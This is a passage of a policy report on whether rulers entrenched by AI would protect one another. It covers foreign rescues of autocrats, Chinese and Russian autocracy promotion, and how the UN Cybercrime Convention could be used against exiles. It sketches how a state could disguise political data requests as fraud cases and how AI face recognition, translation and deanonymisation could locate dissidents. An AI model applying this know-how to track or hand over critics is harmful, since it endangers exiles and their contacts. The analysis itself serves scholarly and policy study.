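Austria didn't return the favour. When Russia went to war with Turkey, Britain and France, Franz Joseph's government demanded in 1854 that Russian troops leave the Danubian principalities, now part of Romania, and then occupied them itself. At the end of 1855 it threatened to join Russia's enemies. The two emperors ruled by similar principles, but their countries wanted the same territory. Tokayev behaved similarly in 2023, but Austria, unlike Kazakhstan, could do Russia real harm.

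The Hungarian campaign also shows that it takes many foreign soldiers to save a great power's ruler after he has lost control of a large territory. The table takes the ratio of foreign soldiers to inhabitants in each rescue and applies it to the current populations of Russia and China, which are rounded.

| Rescue | Foreign troops and police | Inhabitants per foreign soldier | Force needed at that ratio in Russia | Force needed at that ratio in China |
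|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2022 | 2,500 | 7,600 | 19,000 | 180,000 |
| Syria, 2015 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 32,000 | 310,000 |
| Bahrain, 2011 | 1,500 | 800 | 180,000 | 1.8 million |
| Hungary, 1849 | 190,000 | 70 | 2.1 million | 20 million |

The Syrian figure leaves out the tens of thousands of fighters whom Iran organised. Kazakhstan needed so few foreign troops because its own forces did the fighting. A ruler whose police still obey him may need only a token force, which another great power could supply and which would help him mainly through the signal it sent. A ruler whose forces have deserted would need something closer to the Hungarian ratio. In China that would mean 20 million soldiers, which no country could send.

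### How automated force might make rescue cheaper

Machines could change the bottom row of the table. A rescuer could send drones and ground robots without risking many of its own people or relying on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a foreign crowd. It could store the machines in the other country in advance, or run some of them from home. In 2024 Russian planes could bomb Assad's enemies but could not hold Aleppo after his soldiers left. Machines able to hold a city might have kept him in power, if Russia could have spared them from Ukraine.

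A rescuer could also help identify protesters after a crackdown. After the protests of 2011, the University of Bahrain investigated 499 students, partly by going through photographs from social media and asking students to name the people in them. It had expelled 427 by 18 May, though it later took most of them back. Face-recognition software could identify people in such photographs within hours, and a foreign government could run it from abroad.

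A promise to rescue another ruler is easier to believe when the guarantor would risk little. Putin's promise to Lukashenko in 2020 was credible partly because Russian police were close by and the job looked manageable. If a rescue put only replaceable machines at risk, the threatened ruler would have less reason to fear that his guarantor would back out. However, a guarantor who risks so little also has little reason to stay when the rescue goes badly.

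The rescues since 2011 saved rulers from protesters and rebels, but rulers entrenched by AI would have their own machines to suppress both. They would most need outside help if those machines failed, perhaps because a foreign power had corrupted them. If a rescuer sent its own machines, they would face whoever had just defeated similar ones, and the rescuer could lose them the same way. It might do better to send engineers to repair the ruler's systems, but the engineers would also learn how to break them.

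Foreign machines sent to a capital to save its ruler could also be used to unseat him. He could ask to command them, but then his guarantor would be giving its best weapons to a possible rival and could not recall them. If the guarantor kept command, the ruler would depend entirely on its goodwill. Tokayev had foreign troops on his soil for less than two weeks, and was fortunate that Russia took them home. In 1979 Afghanistan's communist leader, Hafizullah Amin, repeatedly asked Moscow for troops to protect his government. Moscow sent them, and on 27 December Soviet special forces, some from a battalion sent to guard him, stormed his palace and killed him.

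## Whether China and Russia promote autocracy or only protect themselves

The rescuers since 2011 also had interests of their own to protect, so we can't tell from the rescues whether any of them cared about autocracy itself. This matters for a cartel because rulers who wanted more of the world to be autocratic would have a reason to protect one another's systems even while they quarrelled over territory or trade. If they wanted only to stay in power, they would drop a fellow autocrat whenever that served them better.

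Rosemary Foot (2021) describes a defensive reading of China's aims, in which it wants only a world where autocracies are safe, and an offensive reading, in which it wants to shrink the space that liberal democracies need to thrive. Scholars of Russia disagree along similar lines. Neither country has a ruler entrenched by AI, so at best the evidence shows the attitudes such a ruler would have when he first became secure.

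### The defensive reading

*A World Safe for Autocracy* (Jessica Chen Weiss, 2019) argues that China has not tried to export revolution or topple democracies since Mao Zedong's time, and that its leaders mainly want to secure the Communist Party's position. Xi Jinping spoke in 2016 of offering the world a "China solution", but in 2017 he told foreign leaders that China would not export its model or ask others to copy it. Weiss doubts that other countries could copy it, because it depends on an enormous home market, abundant labour and a Party that reaches into most of society.

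Weiss accepts that China helps other autocrats through its UN veto, its loans and its sales of surveillance equipment. But she finds that Chinese aid follows Beijing's political interests and depends little on how democratic the recipient is. She applies the same reasoning to Russia's war in Ukraine in a later seminar, which Stanford's APARC research centre summarises in *A World Safe for Autocracy*. She argues that China has limited its support for Russia because it values solidarity with a fellow autocracy less than it fears secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with Russia.

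In *The limits of autocracy promotion* (2015), Lucan Way found a similar pattern in Russia's dealings with its neighbours. Moscow backed autocrats where pro-Russian politicians were in charge, but supported the opposition, and so greater pluralism, where the government was anti-Russian. In Moldova, for example, the communist president, Vladimir Voronin, rejected a Russian plan for the breakaway region of Transnistria in 2003, and Moscow sided with his opponents in the 2005 election. Way found little evidence that Russia had made post-Soviet countries less democratic than they would otherwise have been, partly because conditions for democracy there were already poor.

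Oisín Tansey, a political scientist at King's College London, thinks scholars use "autocracy promotion" too loosely. He would apply the term only when a government intends to strengthen autocracy as a type of regime, largely out of ideological commitment to it. Stalin's creation of communist governments in eastern Europe after 1945 would probably qualify, but selling weapons to a dictator because he is useful would not. This definition makes autocracy promotion hard to prove, since few governments now profess a belief in autocracy and leaders seldom reveal their motives.

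Christian von Soest (2015) uses a term that is easier to apply, "democracy prevention". Autocrats can work together to stop democracy spreading without caring how distant countries are governed. He argues that they mainly want to survive themselves, so they support other autocrats selectively. *Authoritarian Diffusion and Cooperation*, edited by André Bank and Kurt Weyland, also concludes that today's autocrats act more on practical interests than on ideology. Its contributors therefore do not expect democracy to retreat as far as it did when fascism spread between the world wars.

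### The offensive reading

*China's Threat to Global Democracy*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, disputes Weiss's conclusion. It argues that every country uses foreign policy to make the world safe for its own way of life, and that analysts who readily see ideology behind American policy are reluctant to see it behind China's. In a 2019 Brookings essay, Robert Kagan writes that China and Russia are championing anti-liberalism as an alternative to the liberal order.

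The John Locke Foundation, an American free-market think tank, has published a version of this argument in which the Chinese Communist Party feels insecure because a liberal power leads the world. The Party therefore wants its form of government to be "not just protected but privileged", and tries to corrupt and destabilise democracies. On this account, it interferes in other countries to protect itself. A ruler whom AI had made secure might then interfere less, unless he still felt threatened.

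Others look at what China does abroad. Charles Edel and David Shullman argued in *How China Exports Authoritarianism* (2021) that Chinese money, technology and training strengthen repression and weaken democratic institutions, whether or not the recipients copy China's system. Niva Yau examined Chinese commerce ministry files on 795 training courses for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022 for *A Global South with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), a study published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She found that the courses promoted a system in which the state controls both politics and the economy, and that technical subjects often came with lessons on how the Party governs. This is probably the best evidence that China promotes autocracy, because it comes from the Chinese government's own files. But the files only describe what Beijing offered, so they can't show whether any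 of the officials later made their country less democratic.

*Dictating the Agenda* (2025), by Alexander Cooley and Alexander Dukalskis, describes a broader campaign. Liberal ideas once reached autocracies through foreign media, universities, consumer campaigns and international sport. Autocrats now use the same channels to silence critics abroad and spread their own ideas. A Chinese boycott of a company that mentions Xinjiang, for example, uses a tactic that human rights campaigners developed. Much of this protects the Party's reputation, so it could be either self-protection or promotion of autocracy. But it also limits what people in democracies can say, and a purely defensive government might not need to go that far.

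Anne Applebaum's *Autocracy, Inc.* (2024) argues that autocrats cooperate more from self-interest than from shared ideology. The rulers she describes include communists, nationalists and theocrats. She compares them to a loose group of companies, sharing money, police methods and propaganda because each ruler wants to keep his own wealth and power. Their common enemy is the democratic world, whose talk of courts and free elections threatens them all.

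If Applebaum is right, today's cooperation could be a poor guide to whether entrenched rulers would form a cartel. Bank and Weyland's contributors also see autocrats' cooperation mainly as protection against Western efforts to spread democracy. If the United States had an entrenched ruler too, those efforts would largely end, and the Chinese and Russian rulers would lose one of their main reasons for working together. On the strongest version of the view that they promote autocracy, they would welcome the new American autocracy and want to preserve it. If they only protect themselves, they would have one less reason to fear Washington, but it would still be their strongest rival.

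### When a fellow autocrat becomes a nuisance

The best-known cases don't show which reading is right, because interest and ideology favored the same actions. Kuntz and Odinius list three explanations for Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014, any of which could have led Putin to act in much the same way. He may have feared that a successful revolt next door would set a precedent, wanted to keep Ukraine in Russia's sphere of influence, or needed a boost to his popularity.

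China and Russia have not always protected autocrats who became inconvenient. In February 2011 both voted to impose sanctions on Qaddafi's government and refer him to the International Criminal Court. A month later they did not veto the Security Council resolution authorising the intervention that brought him down. Weiss writes that China learned from this and, during Syria's civil war, saved its veto for resolutions that it thought threatened forcible regime change. She also writes that China sold weapons to Sudan's government during the mass killing in Darfur, but pressed it to accept peacekeepers when the 2008 Beijing Olympics drew criticism.

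Beijing also did nothing to save Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's president and an old friend of China, when the army took power in November 2017. The army chief, Constantino Chiwenga, had visited Beijing days earlier. China called the visit a normal military exchange, and nobody has shown that its government approved the coup. But China worked comfortably with Mugabe's successor, who came from the same party.

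China has gone further in Myanmar, where in 2021 the army overthrew an elected government that was on good terms with Beijing. In October 2023 an alliance of rebel groups attacked the army near the Chinese border. Beijing apparently gave its tacit consent because the generals had failed to shut down criminal gangs there that were defrauding people in China. When the rebels took the city of Lashio in 2024 and the regime looked close to collapse, China closed border crossings and pressed the rebels to stop fighting. They handed Lashio back in April 2025. Beijing let a fellow autocracy be badly weakened but stepped in to prevent its collapse, probably because it feared chaos on its border and damage to its pipelines across the country.

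China has also adjusted quickly when friendly autocrats lost elections. *Fears of Influence* (Kurlantzick, 2019) reports that essentially the same coalition ruled Malaysia from independence until 2018, and that democracies condemned the unfair campaign that year. The prime minister, Najib Razak, had signed large contracts with Chinese companies. He still lost, and the following year China agreed to cut the price of a major railway by about a third to satisfy his successor.

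These cases fit the view that China and Russia only protect themselves, but they don't rule out a weak preference for autocracy, since even a government that sincerely favors it may give way when promoting it would require a large sacrifice. A weak preference would be easier to see where acting on it required almost no sacrifice.

Mongolia has about 3.5 million people, borders only China and Russia, and has been a democracy since the early 1990s. Either neighbour could do it enormous harm. China punished it after the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016, suspending loan talks and charging new fees on goods at the border until Mongolia promised not to invite him again. But that dispute was about Tibet, which Beijing regards as a question of sovereignty, and neither power appears to have made a serious effort to end Mongolia's democracy.

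Russia has even more control over Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria, three breakaway regions that depend on its soldiers and money. Blakkisrud and Kolstø, in *Russia's Neighborhood Policy and Its Eurasian Client States*, argue that Moscow could dictate election results in all three but has increasingly chosen not to, because the regions are unlikely to try to escape its control. But in November 2024, protesters in Abkhazia forced out the president over an agreement giving Russian investors more rights. Moscow, which had already cut its subsidies, openly favoured the eventual winner of the 2025 election. Russia seems to have worried about Abkhazia's elections only when its own interests were at risk.

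A leadership school in Tanzania is better evidence that China promotes autocracy. It opened in 2022 with about $40 million from China's Communist Party, and trains members of six parties that have governed southern African countries since independence or the end of white rule. Those countries include South Africa and Namibia, which are democracies. Beijing could have won these parties' friendship with roads and loans alone, but it also taught them how a party keeps power. However, the parties were already friendly to China, so it stood to gain if they used the lessons to stay in power.

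### Clubs of autocrats

Large studies can check whether these cases are typical. Several have looked at regional organisations, because autocrats could use them to protect one another. *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard 2022) examines whether organisations full of autocracies can act as "protective cartels". This report uses "cartel" more strictly, since most of these organisations have no great-power members and few can punish cheating.

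Cottiero and Haggard studied autocracies between 1951 and 2010. For each country and year, they averaged the democracy scores of its fellow members across all the regional organisations it belonged to. The scores run from 0 to 10, and 5 roughly separates autocracies from electoral democracies. They then compared each country with itself at other times, allowing for its wealth, growth, oil, military rule and starting score, and for the possibility that rulers who dislike reform seek out autocratic organisations.

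Autocracies became only slightly less democratic after joining more autocratic groups of countries. The table shows how much a country's score changes with a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each factor.

| Years later | More autocratic fellow members | More organisations shared with China | More organisations shared with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| Three | −0.18 | +0.14 | −0.21 |
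| Five | −0.31 | +0.26 | −0.32 |

A country that scored 3 would fall to about 2.7 after five years among more autocratic members. The one-year figures are statistically weak. The link also disappeared when Cottiero and Haggard gave richer members more weight. They attribute this to the concentration of wealth in democracies, but it means that the results do not show that powerful members have the most influence.

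Autocracies that belonged to more of the same organisations as Russia became less democratic, while those that shared more with China became more democratic. If China had been using these organisations to spread autocracy, autocracies that shared more of them with China should have become less democratic. But Cottiero and Haggard included shared memberships only to check that these didn't explain their main result, and their data end in 2010, two years before Xi took power.

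In *Clubs of autocrats* (2021), Maria Debre followed 120 autocratic regimes and their memberships in 70 regional organisations between 1946 and 2010, and found that regimes in more autocratic organisations lasted longer. In an interview about her later book, *Five Questions on How Dictators’ Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (2025), she said that belonging to a highly autocratic club such as the Gulf Cooperation Council raises a regime's chances of survival more than sixfold. She presumably means that membership cuts the risk of collapse to less than a sixth of what it would otherwise be, since most regimes already survive from one year to the next. Oil money and American protection could also have helped the Gulf monarchies, though her statistical model takes other explanations into account.

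Debre found that the clubs protected regimes from protests and opposition movements but not from military coups. She suggests that members have less to fear from coups in other countries because coups, unlike protests, mostly don't spread across borders. For example, after Zimbabwe's violent and fraudulent election of 2008, the Southern African Development Community blocked critical reports, resisted calls for intervention and helped broker a deal that kept Mugabe in office. When his own side removed him in 2017, it did not protect him. Debre concludes that these clubs protect regimes rather than individual leaders.

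Cottiero and Haggard's survey of the clubs' activities supports the same conclusion. Of the 29 most autocratic organisations, 24 had police cooperation agreements and 20 had sent election observers, who often praised rigged votes. Twelve had sent troops into a member state. Only four had a treaty condemning coups or other irregular changes of power.

An entrenched ruler would therefore gain little from such a club, which would protect him against mass protests but not against insiders backed by a foreign power. Its members might even welcome his successor.

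China and Russia founded one important club, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, with four Central Asian states in 2001. Its treaties cover police work, terrorism and non-interference. In 2007 its members held an exercise in which a government asked for help against terrorists trying to seize control of the state. But its members have not committed to defend one another, and it has never sent troops to save a member. Debre notes that an autocratic club does not need a dominant power to work, which might encourage rulers who see themselves as equals. Her examples, though, are clubs whose members mostly had little ability to overthrow one another.

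### What Xi and Putin have promised each other

China and Russia have set out their position in a series of joint statements. Putin and Xi signed the most famous one on 4 February 2022, the opening day of the Beijing Winter Olympics and twenty days before Russia invaded Ukraine. They declared that their friendship had no limits and that no area of cooperation was forbidden. They also opposed colour revolutions and promised to work together more closely against outside interference in the countries around them. That promise went beyond non-interference because it implied active help, but they did not say what the help would be.

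China and Russia claimed that both had long democratic traditions and that only a country's own people could judge whether it was democratic. They did not praise autocracy. This is not autocracy promotion on Tansey's definition, but on the offensive reading it is an attack on the idea of democracy, because it would mean that no outsider was entitled to call a country a dictatorship.

The war soon showed that the friendship had limits. China bought Russian oil and sold Russia machine tools and electronics that its arms factories needed, but did not recognise its annexations in Ukraine. In April 2023 Fu Cong, then China's ambassador to the European Union, dismissed the phrase "no limits" as rhetoric. The statement that Xi and Putin had signed in Moscow the month before also omitted the phrase, and described the two countries' relationship as neither an alliance nor a confrontation with anyone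 else. But they did agree in it that their police ministers would meet every year and work together to prevent colour revolutions.

Later statements mostly kept to this formula. In May 2024 China opposed outside interference in Russia's internal affairs and supported Russia's efforts to stay secure and stable, while Russia repeated that Taiwan was part of China. The two leaders met again in Moscow in May 2025 and pledged closer coordination. Their May 2026 statement kept to non-interference and non-alliance.

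Over four years, China and Russia have become more precise about police cooperation but have never promised to rescue each other. They have also had good reason to sound closer than they are, since both wanted Washington to worry. China called Wagner's mutiny an internal affair only three months after the two governments had agreed to cooperate against colour revolutions, which is consistent with the lack of any promise to rescue each other.

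### How much solidarity there is, and how to find out more

The evidence suggests that China and Russia choose whom to help mainly to protect themselves. Both have dropped autocrats who became a burden and worked with friendly democracies. The case that they promote autocracy is stronger when judged by the effects of their actions, especially since Xi took power, because training courses and attacks on critics abroad can damage democracies whatever the motive. They do show some solidarity with other autocracies by sharing police methods and providing diplomatic cover, but this demands little of them, and neither has taken a large risk solely to save a fellow autocracy.

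Weiss suggests that this leaves room for autocracies and democracies to coexist if both interfere less in each other's societies. Such a pact would not depend on a shared belief in autocracy, and rulers who think as Weiss says China's do could sign it for purely selfish reasons. But guaranteeing one another's rule would commit them to more, because each would have to use his own resources to save a rival whose successor might suit him just as well.

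Researchers could test some of this now by extending Cottiero and Haggard's study to 2025, to see whether belonging to the same organisations as China is still associated with more democracy under Xi. They could also use Yau's files to check whether Beijing teaches party control to officials from friendly democracies as often as to those from autocracies. If it does, and if those democracies later pass Chinese-style laws on media or civil society more often than similar countries whose officials did not attend, the case that China promotes autocracy would be much stronger. Soviet archives settled many arguments about Stalin's aims in eastern Europe, but the equivalent Chinese and Russian records will probably stay closed for decades.

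The most direct test of China's loyalty to Putin himself would be a palace coup in Moscow by someone who promised Beijing the same oil, quiet border and votes at the United Nations. Nothing in the record so far suggests that Xi would try to restore Putin.

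## Handing over dissidents: the UN Convention against Cybercrime

China might not rescue Putin, but autocrats regularly do one another smaller favours. One of the most common is handing over a critic who has fled abroad. Researchers call a government's pursuit of its critics beyond its borders transnational repression. It includes murder, kidnapping and threats to relatives, and it is much easier when the host government helps.

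Rulers want exiles back because exiles can publish what newspapers at home can't, raise money and lobby foreign governments for sanctions. An entrenched ruler might worry less than today's autocrats about exiles inspiring protests. But exiles would be the only opponents his own cameras couldn't follow, and a foreign power that wanted to replace him could choose one of them as his successor.

The host usually gives up little by handing over an exile. Exiles can't vote there, most have few powerful friends, and the police can arrest one and put him on a plane within a day. Handovers would also be easier to check than a non-interference pact, because a ruler knows whether the prisoner has arrived but may never learn whether a rival has stopped plotting against him. In 2024 Human Rights Watch described a "swap mart" in south-east Asia, in which Thailand let its neighbours seize their dissidents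 on Thai soil while Thai dissidents disappeared in those countries.

### What Freedom House has counted

Freedom House, a Washington organisation that monitors political freedom, keeps the best-known count of governments' attempts to silence critics abroad. Its latest report, *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), records 126 physical incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. At least 54 governments have made such attempts, and China is the leading perpetrator. The total for 2024 was 160, according to Freedom House's *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression*. The drop need not mean that governments have relented, because one mass deportation can change the total a great deal and researchers can count only the incidents that become known.

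Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 97 of the 126 incidents in 2025. The host country's own officers usually carry these out, so around three-quarters of the incidents probably depended on the host's help or carelessness.

In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. Its deputy foreign minister said the deportation helped Thailand avoid "retaliation from China". China later promised investment in Thai farming, car-making and data centres. Thailand was giving a stronger neighbour what it wanted, and it lost little by handing over the Uyghurs.

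Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania help one another against dissidents on more equal terms. Kenyan police helped Ugandan agents seize the Ugandan opposition leader Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in November 2024. Kenya first denied this, then admitted it the following May and defended it by citing trade between the two countries. Besigye is now on trial for treason. In July 2025 a Kenyan protester, Mwabili Mwagodi, briefly disappeared in Tanzania after criticising Kenya's security forces online. All three governments were worried about protests or elections, so each had something to gain from the others' help.

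### From a Russian draft to a UN treaty

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could give such requests a legal channel open to every country. Russia presented the first draft in 2016 at a forum that its security service, the FSB, ran for foreign intelligence chiefs, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an explainer from the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza. Many countries already belonged to the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Russia had helped to draft but never signed. Alexander Seger, who long ran the Budapest Convention's committee, argues in Just Security that Russia cared less about catching hackers than about getting other states to accept government control of information.

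In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations, according to ISOC Live's *The UN Cybercrime Convention Negotiations* (2024). Russia's 2021 draft would have criminalised extremism, the rehabilitation of Nazism and incitement to "subversive or armed activity". Western governments joined the talks and removed all of these. The final text has eleven offences, including hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and money laundering.

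Russia did better on the sharing of evidence. An early UN draft left open whether states would share electronic evidence of the treaty's own offences, of serious crimes, or of any crime. Negotiators settled on serious crimes. Iran, with Russian support, then tried to delete one of the human-rights clauses, the entire article on safeguards, and the right to refuse politically motivated requests. It lost every vote, and more than 100 countries opposed the first two deletions.

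The General Assembly adopted the Convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. By the end of the two-day ceremony it had 72 signatures, including those of Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, France and Britain, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. By 4 December 2026 it had 96, not including the United States, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. The Convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so no government has yet been able to make a request under it. Meduza expected the Convention to reach Russia's parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations attached.

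### What one state must do for another

The treaty defines a serious crime as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025). The table lists what one member, A, can ask of another, B.

| What A can ask for | For which offences | What B must do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data safe from deletion (Article 42) | Any serious crime | Act quickly, even if the conduct is legal in B, with a few exceptions |
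| Hand over stored data (Articles 40 and 44) | Any serious crime | Help, unless the conduct is legal in B or another ground for refusal applies |
| Record messages, or data about them, as people send them (Articles 45 and 46) | Any serious crime | Try to help, within its own law |
| Help to find a suspect (Article 41) | Apparently any serious crime | Assist through an office that is open day and night |
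| Extradite someone (Article 37) | Only the eleven offences in the Convention | Treat the offence as extraditable if it is a crime in both countries, subject to B's own law |

The convention's definition of a serious crime doesn't specify whose law sets the maximum sentence. Meduza assumes that both countries must treat the act as serious. On a looser reading, the requesting country could make almost any offence count as serious by raising its own maximum penalty to four years, and another country would be free to help even if the conduct were legal there.

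### One request, sent to two countries

Suppose a journalist from A has fled abroad and runs a news channel on a messaging service. A's prosecutors accuse her of spreading false information about the army, an offence that carries up to six years in prison.

Suppose first that she lives in B, another autocracy, where the messaging company keeps its servers. A's police call B's contact office, and B orders the company to keep her data for at least 60 days without telling her. A then sends a written request that summarises the case, lists the data it wants and asks B to keep everything secret. B's police search the servers and pass on her messages, her contacts and the places she logged in from.

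B could have refused, because Article 40 lets a state decline to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the purpose is to punish someone for her political opinions. But it doesn't require B to refuse. Article 6 forbids both governments to treat the Convention as permission to suppress free expression, and requires them to follow human-rights law. The journalist can do little to enforce these rules, because she may never learn of the request and can seek protection only in B's own courts. Another member state could complain to arbitrators and then to the International Court of Justice, but members may opt out of this procedure, as all three countries that have ratified so far have done.

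A may also want the journalist herself. Her alleged crime is not one of the eleven, so the extradition article does not cover it. A's prosecutors could add a charge that it does cover, such as fraud if she collected donations, or illegal access if she published leaked files. Azerbaijan and Vietnam have declared that they will accept the Convention as a legal basis for extradition. But B hardly needs to extradite her, because it can cancel her residence permit and deport her.

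If two states already have a legal-assistance treaty with each other, its terms replace most of the Convention's rules on requests, unless they agree otherwise. Russia and China have had such a treaty since 1992, so the Convention would probably change little between them.

Now suppose that she and the messaging company are both in C, a democracy with independent courts where criticising a foreign army is legal. C may have to preserve her data at first, unless it has reserved the right not to in such cases, but it can refuse to hand the data over because the conduct is legal in C or because the request is political. C has to give A a reason for refusing, and the journalist stays in C.

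A could draft its next request more carefully. It might write that a donor accuses her of fraud, which is a crime in both countries, and ask for her channel's payment records. The official in C who reads the request knows only what A has told him, and A has asked him not to discuss it. He can ask A for more information, and C's law may require a judge's approval. If he notices nothing wrong, A gets a list of her donors. Any who live in A would then be in danger, even though she would still be safe in C.

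Much of what exiles write is stored on American companies' servers in the United States. A could not use the Convention to reach those servers as long as Washington stays out of it.

### Whether officials would spot a political request

Human Rights Watch, the UN human rights office and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, pressed negotiators to narrow the treaty. Human Rights Watch warned that in some countries peaceful criticism or a same-sex relationship carries a sentence long enough to count as a serious crime under the treaty. The EFF objected that the safeguards depend on each country's own law, so they are weakest where people need them most, and that secrecy would stop people from challenging requests. In 2024 the UN office told negotiators that the draft still had significant shortcomings.

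*The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, went further and warned that Russia might use the treaty to force the United States to assist it. That seems wrong. The United States has not signed, and even a member could refuse on the grounds that the conduct was legal under its own law or that the prosecution was political.

Defenders of the Convention reply that real criminals benefit from the current delays in sharing evidence across borders. *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, points out that getting electronic evidence from another country can take months or years, by which time a fraud gang has moved its money and destroyed its servers. *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026), an opinion piece in the Dominican newspaper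 Diario Libre, stresses that the new powers come with oversight, clear limits and a right to a remedy. Seger distrusts Russia's motives and expects it to try to use the Convention against dissidents, but he thinks the safeguards set a useful precedent for later UN treaties.

A careful democracy can refuse a request, as the defenders say, but its officials may not recognise a disguised one. The best evidence comes from Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of 196 countries. A member can ask it to issue a Red Notice, a request to police everywhere to find someone and hold him for possible extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids political cases, but Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan linked at least 11 of the incidents in 2025 to its notices. In May 2025, for example, it confirmed that it had issued notices against two Salvadoran human rights lawyers living in Spain. It later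 withdrew them as politically motivated, but the lawyers faced extradition proceedings before Spain gave them asylum in 2026.

Interpol has 45 people to check more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, or about one per person per working day, and they also check other alerts. Under its rules, a member's request is generally presumed to be reasonable. Interpol tightened its checks on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, yet leaked documents showed that it still approved 90% of Russian requests. About half of the people who complained about Russian notices naming them succeeded. Those who complain probably have the strongest cases, so the share of all Russian requests that were political may be lower than half, but many political requests still got past staff who had been told to look for them.

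A justice ministry handling requests under the Convention need not presume that A is honest, and it can consult judges. But it would lack one check that Interpol has. People often discover a Red Notice when a border guard stops them, and can then complain, whereas the journalist whose donor list C secretly handed over might never find out.

Governments already disagree about how much outsiders will be able to see. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* expects members to review periodically how each of them applies the treaty, without any power to punish. Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026) reports that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for independent groups at members' meetings, and that some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. Under such a rule, a human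 rights group might have to describe the journalist's case without naming A.

Russia still wants the Convention to cover its original list of crimes. When the General Assembly adopted the Convention, it ordered talks on a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that could add offences. The first session is due in Vienna in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla describe a Russian draft from June 2026 that covers extremism, public disorder and certain statements about history, with a catch-all for other harmful acts committed online. China's draft would criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. If members adopted either draft and A and B both joined, the extradition article would probably cover something close to the journalist's actual offence.

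Members can't consider adopting a protocol that adds offences until the Convention has 60 parties, and it has three. If they then failed to reach consensus, adoption would need a two-thirds vote. Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the European Union have questioned the need for new offences, and according to an article in Lawfare, Russia is unlikely to win enough support. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so even if one were adopted, its members might mostly be autocracies.

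### How autocracies manage without the treaty

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is already such a club. When six states founded it in June 2001, they also signed the Shanghai Convention, a separate treaty that commits them to treat terrorism, separatism and extremism as extraditable offences and to ensure that political, religious or ethnic considerations never excuse them. The UN Convention's refusal clause does almost the reverse. Under a 2009 agreement that Seger describes, members also promised to counter information that "distorts the perception of the political system". By the end of September 2026, every member except Pakistan had signed the UN Convention too.

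The organisation also runs an anti-terrorism centre in Tashkent, which keeps a shared list of wanted people and groups. According to Alexander Cooley, the list grew from about 400 people in 2006 to about 1,100 in 2010. Outsiders can't check who is on it or why.

In practice, members have returned many people to one another, but not everyone. In 2011 Kazakhstan extradited Ershidin Israil, a Uyghur teacher whom the UN refugee agency had recognised as a refugee, to China on terrorism charges. In 2018 it could have done the same to Sayragul Sauytbay, an ethnic Kazakh who had fled China and described working in a detention camp there. Crowds of Kazakhs supported her at her trial for crossing the border illegally. The judge let her stay, though Kazakhstan refused her asylum and she moved to Sweden. Public support for her had made it politically harder to send her back. A host with an entrenched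 ruler would feel less of that pressure.

Governments may ignore courts that block a handover. In 2011 a group of men seized Savriddin Dzhurayev, a Tajik refugee, in Moscow and put him on a plane to Tajikistan, although the European Court of Human Rights had told Russia not to send him back. The court later found that Russian officials must have been involved, so a treaty with better safeguards would not have helped him.

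The Convention would therefore add little to cooperation between autocracies that already work together. It would matter more between countries with no other agreement, especially when an autocracy sends a request to a democracy that currently has no duty to answer it.

### What AI would add

Two governments often each hold part of the information needed to find an exile. His home state has his photographs, recordings of his voice and the names of people he grew up with. The host state has street camera footage, phone records and border data. AI would make it much easier to combine this information.

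Face recognition is the simplest case. The home state could send a list of photographs, and the host could search its own cameras and return only the matches, without letting a foreign service into its network. Errors would limit how many people the host could search for. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Searching for 40 exiles in a city of 10 million people would produce about 400 false matches, which police could check in a few days. A list of 40,000 would produce about 400,000. Police might arrest some of the wrongly matched people before anyone noticed the mistake.

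AI translation would help most when the host's police can't read the exile's language. If his phone holds 200,000 messages of a dozen words each, a translator working at 2,500 words a day would need about four years to get through all 2.4 million words. A language model could translate them in hours and pick out everyone who had sent money or planned a meeting. Arresting one exile could then expose his whole network in both countries, so the home state would have reason to offer more for him, or to settle for a copy of his phone.

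AI search could also link an anonymous account to its owner by comparing writing style, posting times and small personal details across millions of posts. A host government with access to the platform's records could then confirm the guess. This would make requests for data more useful, and the Convention makes such requests easier than extradition.

A government could also use language models to write thousands of plausible fraud cases and send them to every democracy in the treaty. Officials might face a hundred requests for every one they see now. They could use AI to check for invented victims or repeated wording, but the outcome would depend on whether justice ministries adopted AI as quickly as the secret police did.

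### Why a rival might keep the exiles

Unlike Thailand and Kenya, great powers have a reason to refuse these trades, because they may one day want to use an exile with a following at home to unseat a rival. In April 1917 Germany let Lenin travel home from Switzerland through its territory, hoping he would weaken Russia. His party took power that November, and Russia left the war the following March.

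A request also reveals to the host which exile the ruler fears and roughly what his police already know. A friendly host would use this to make the arrest, but a rival might use it to recruit the exile. Rulers who expected that would request only minor critics.

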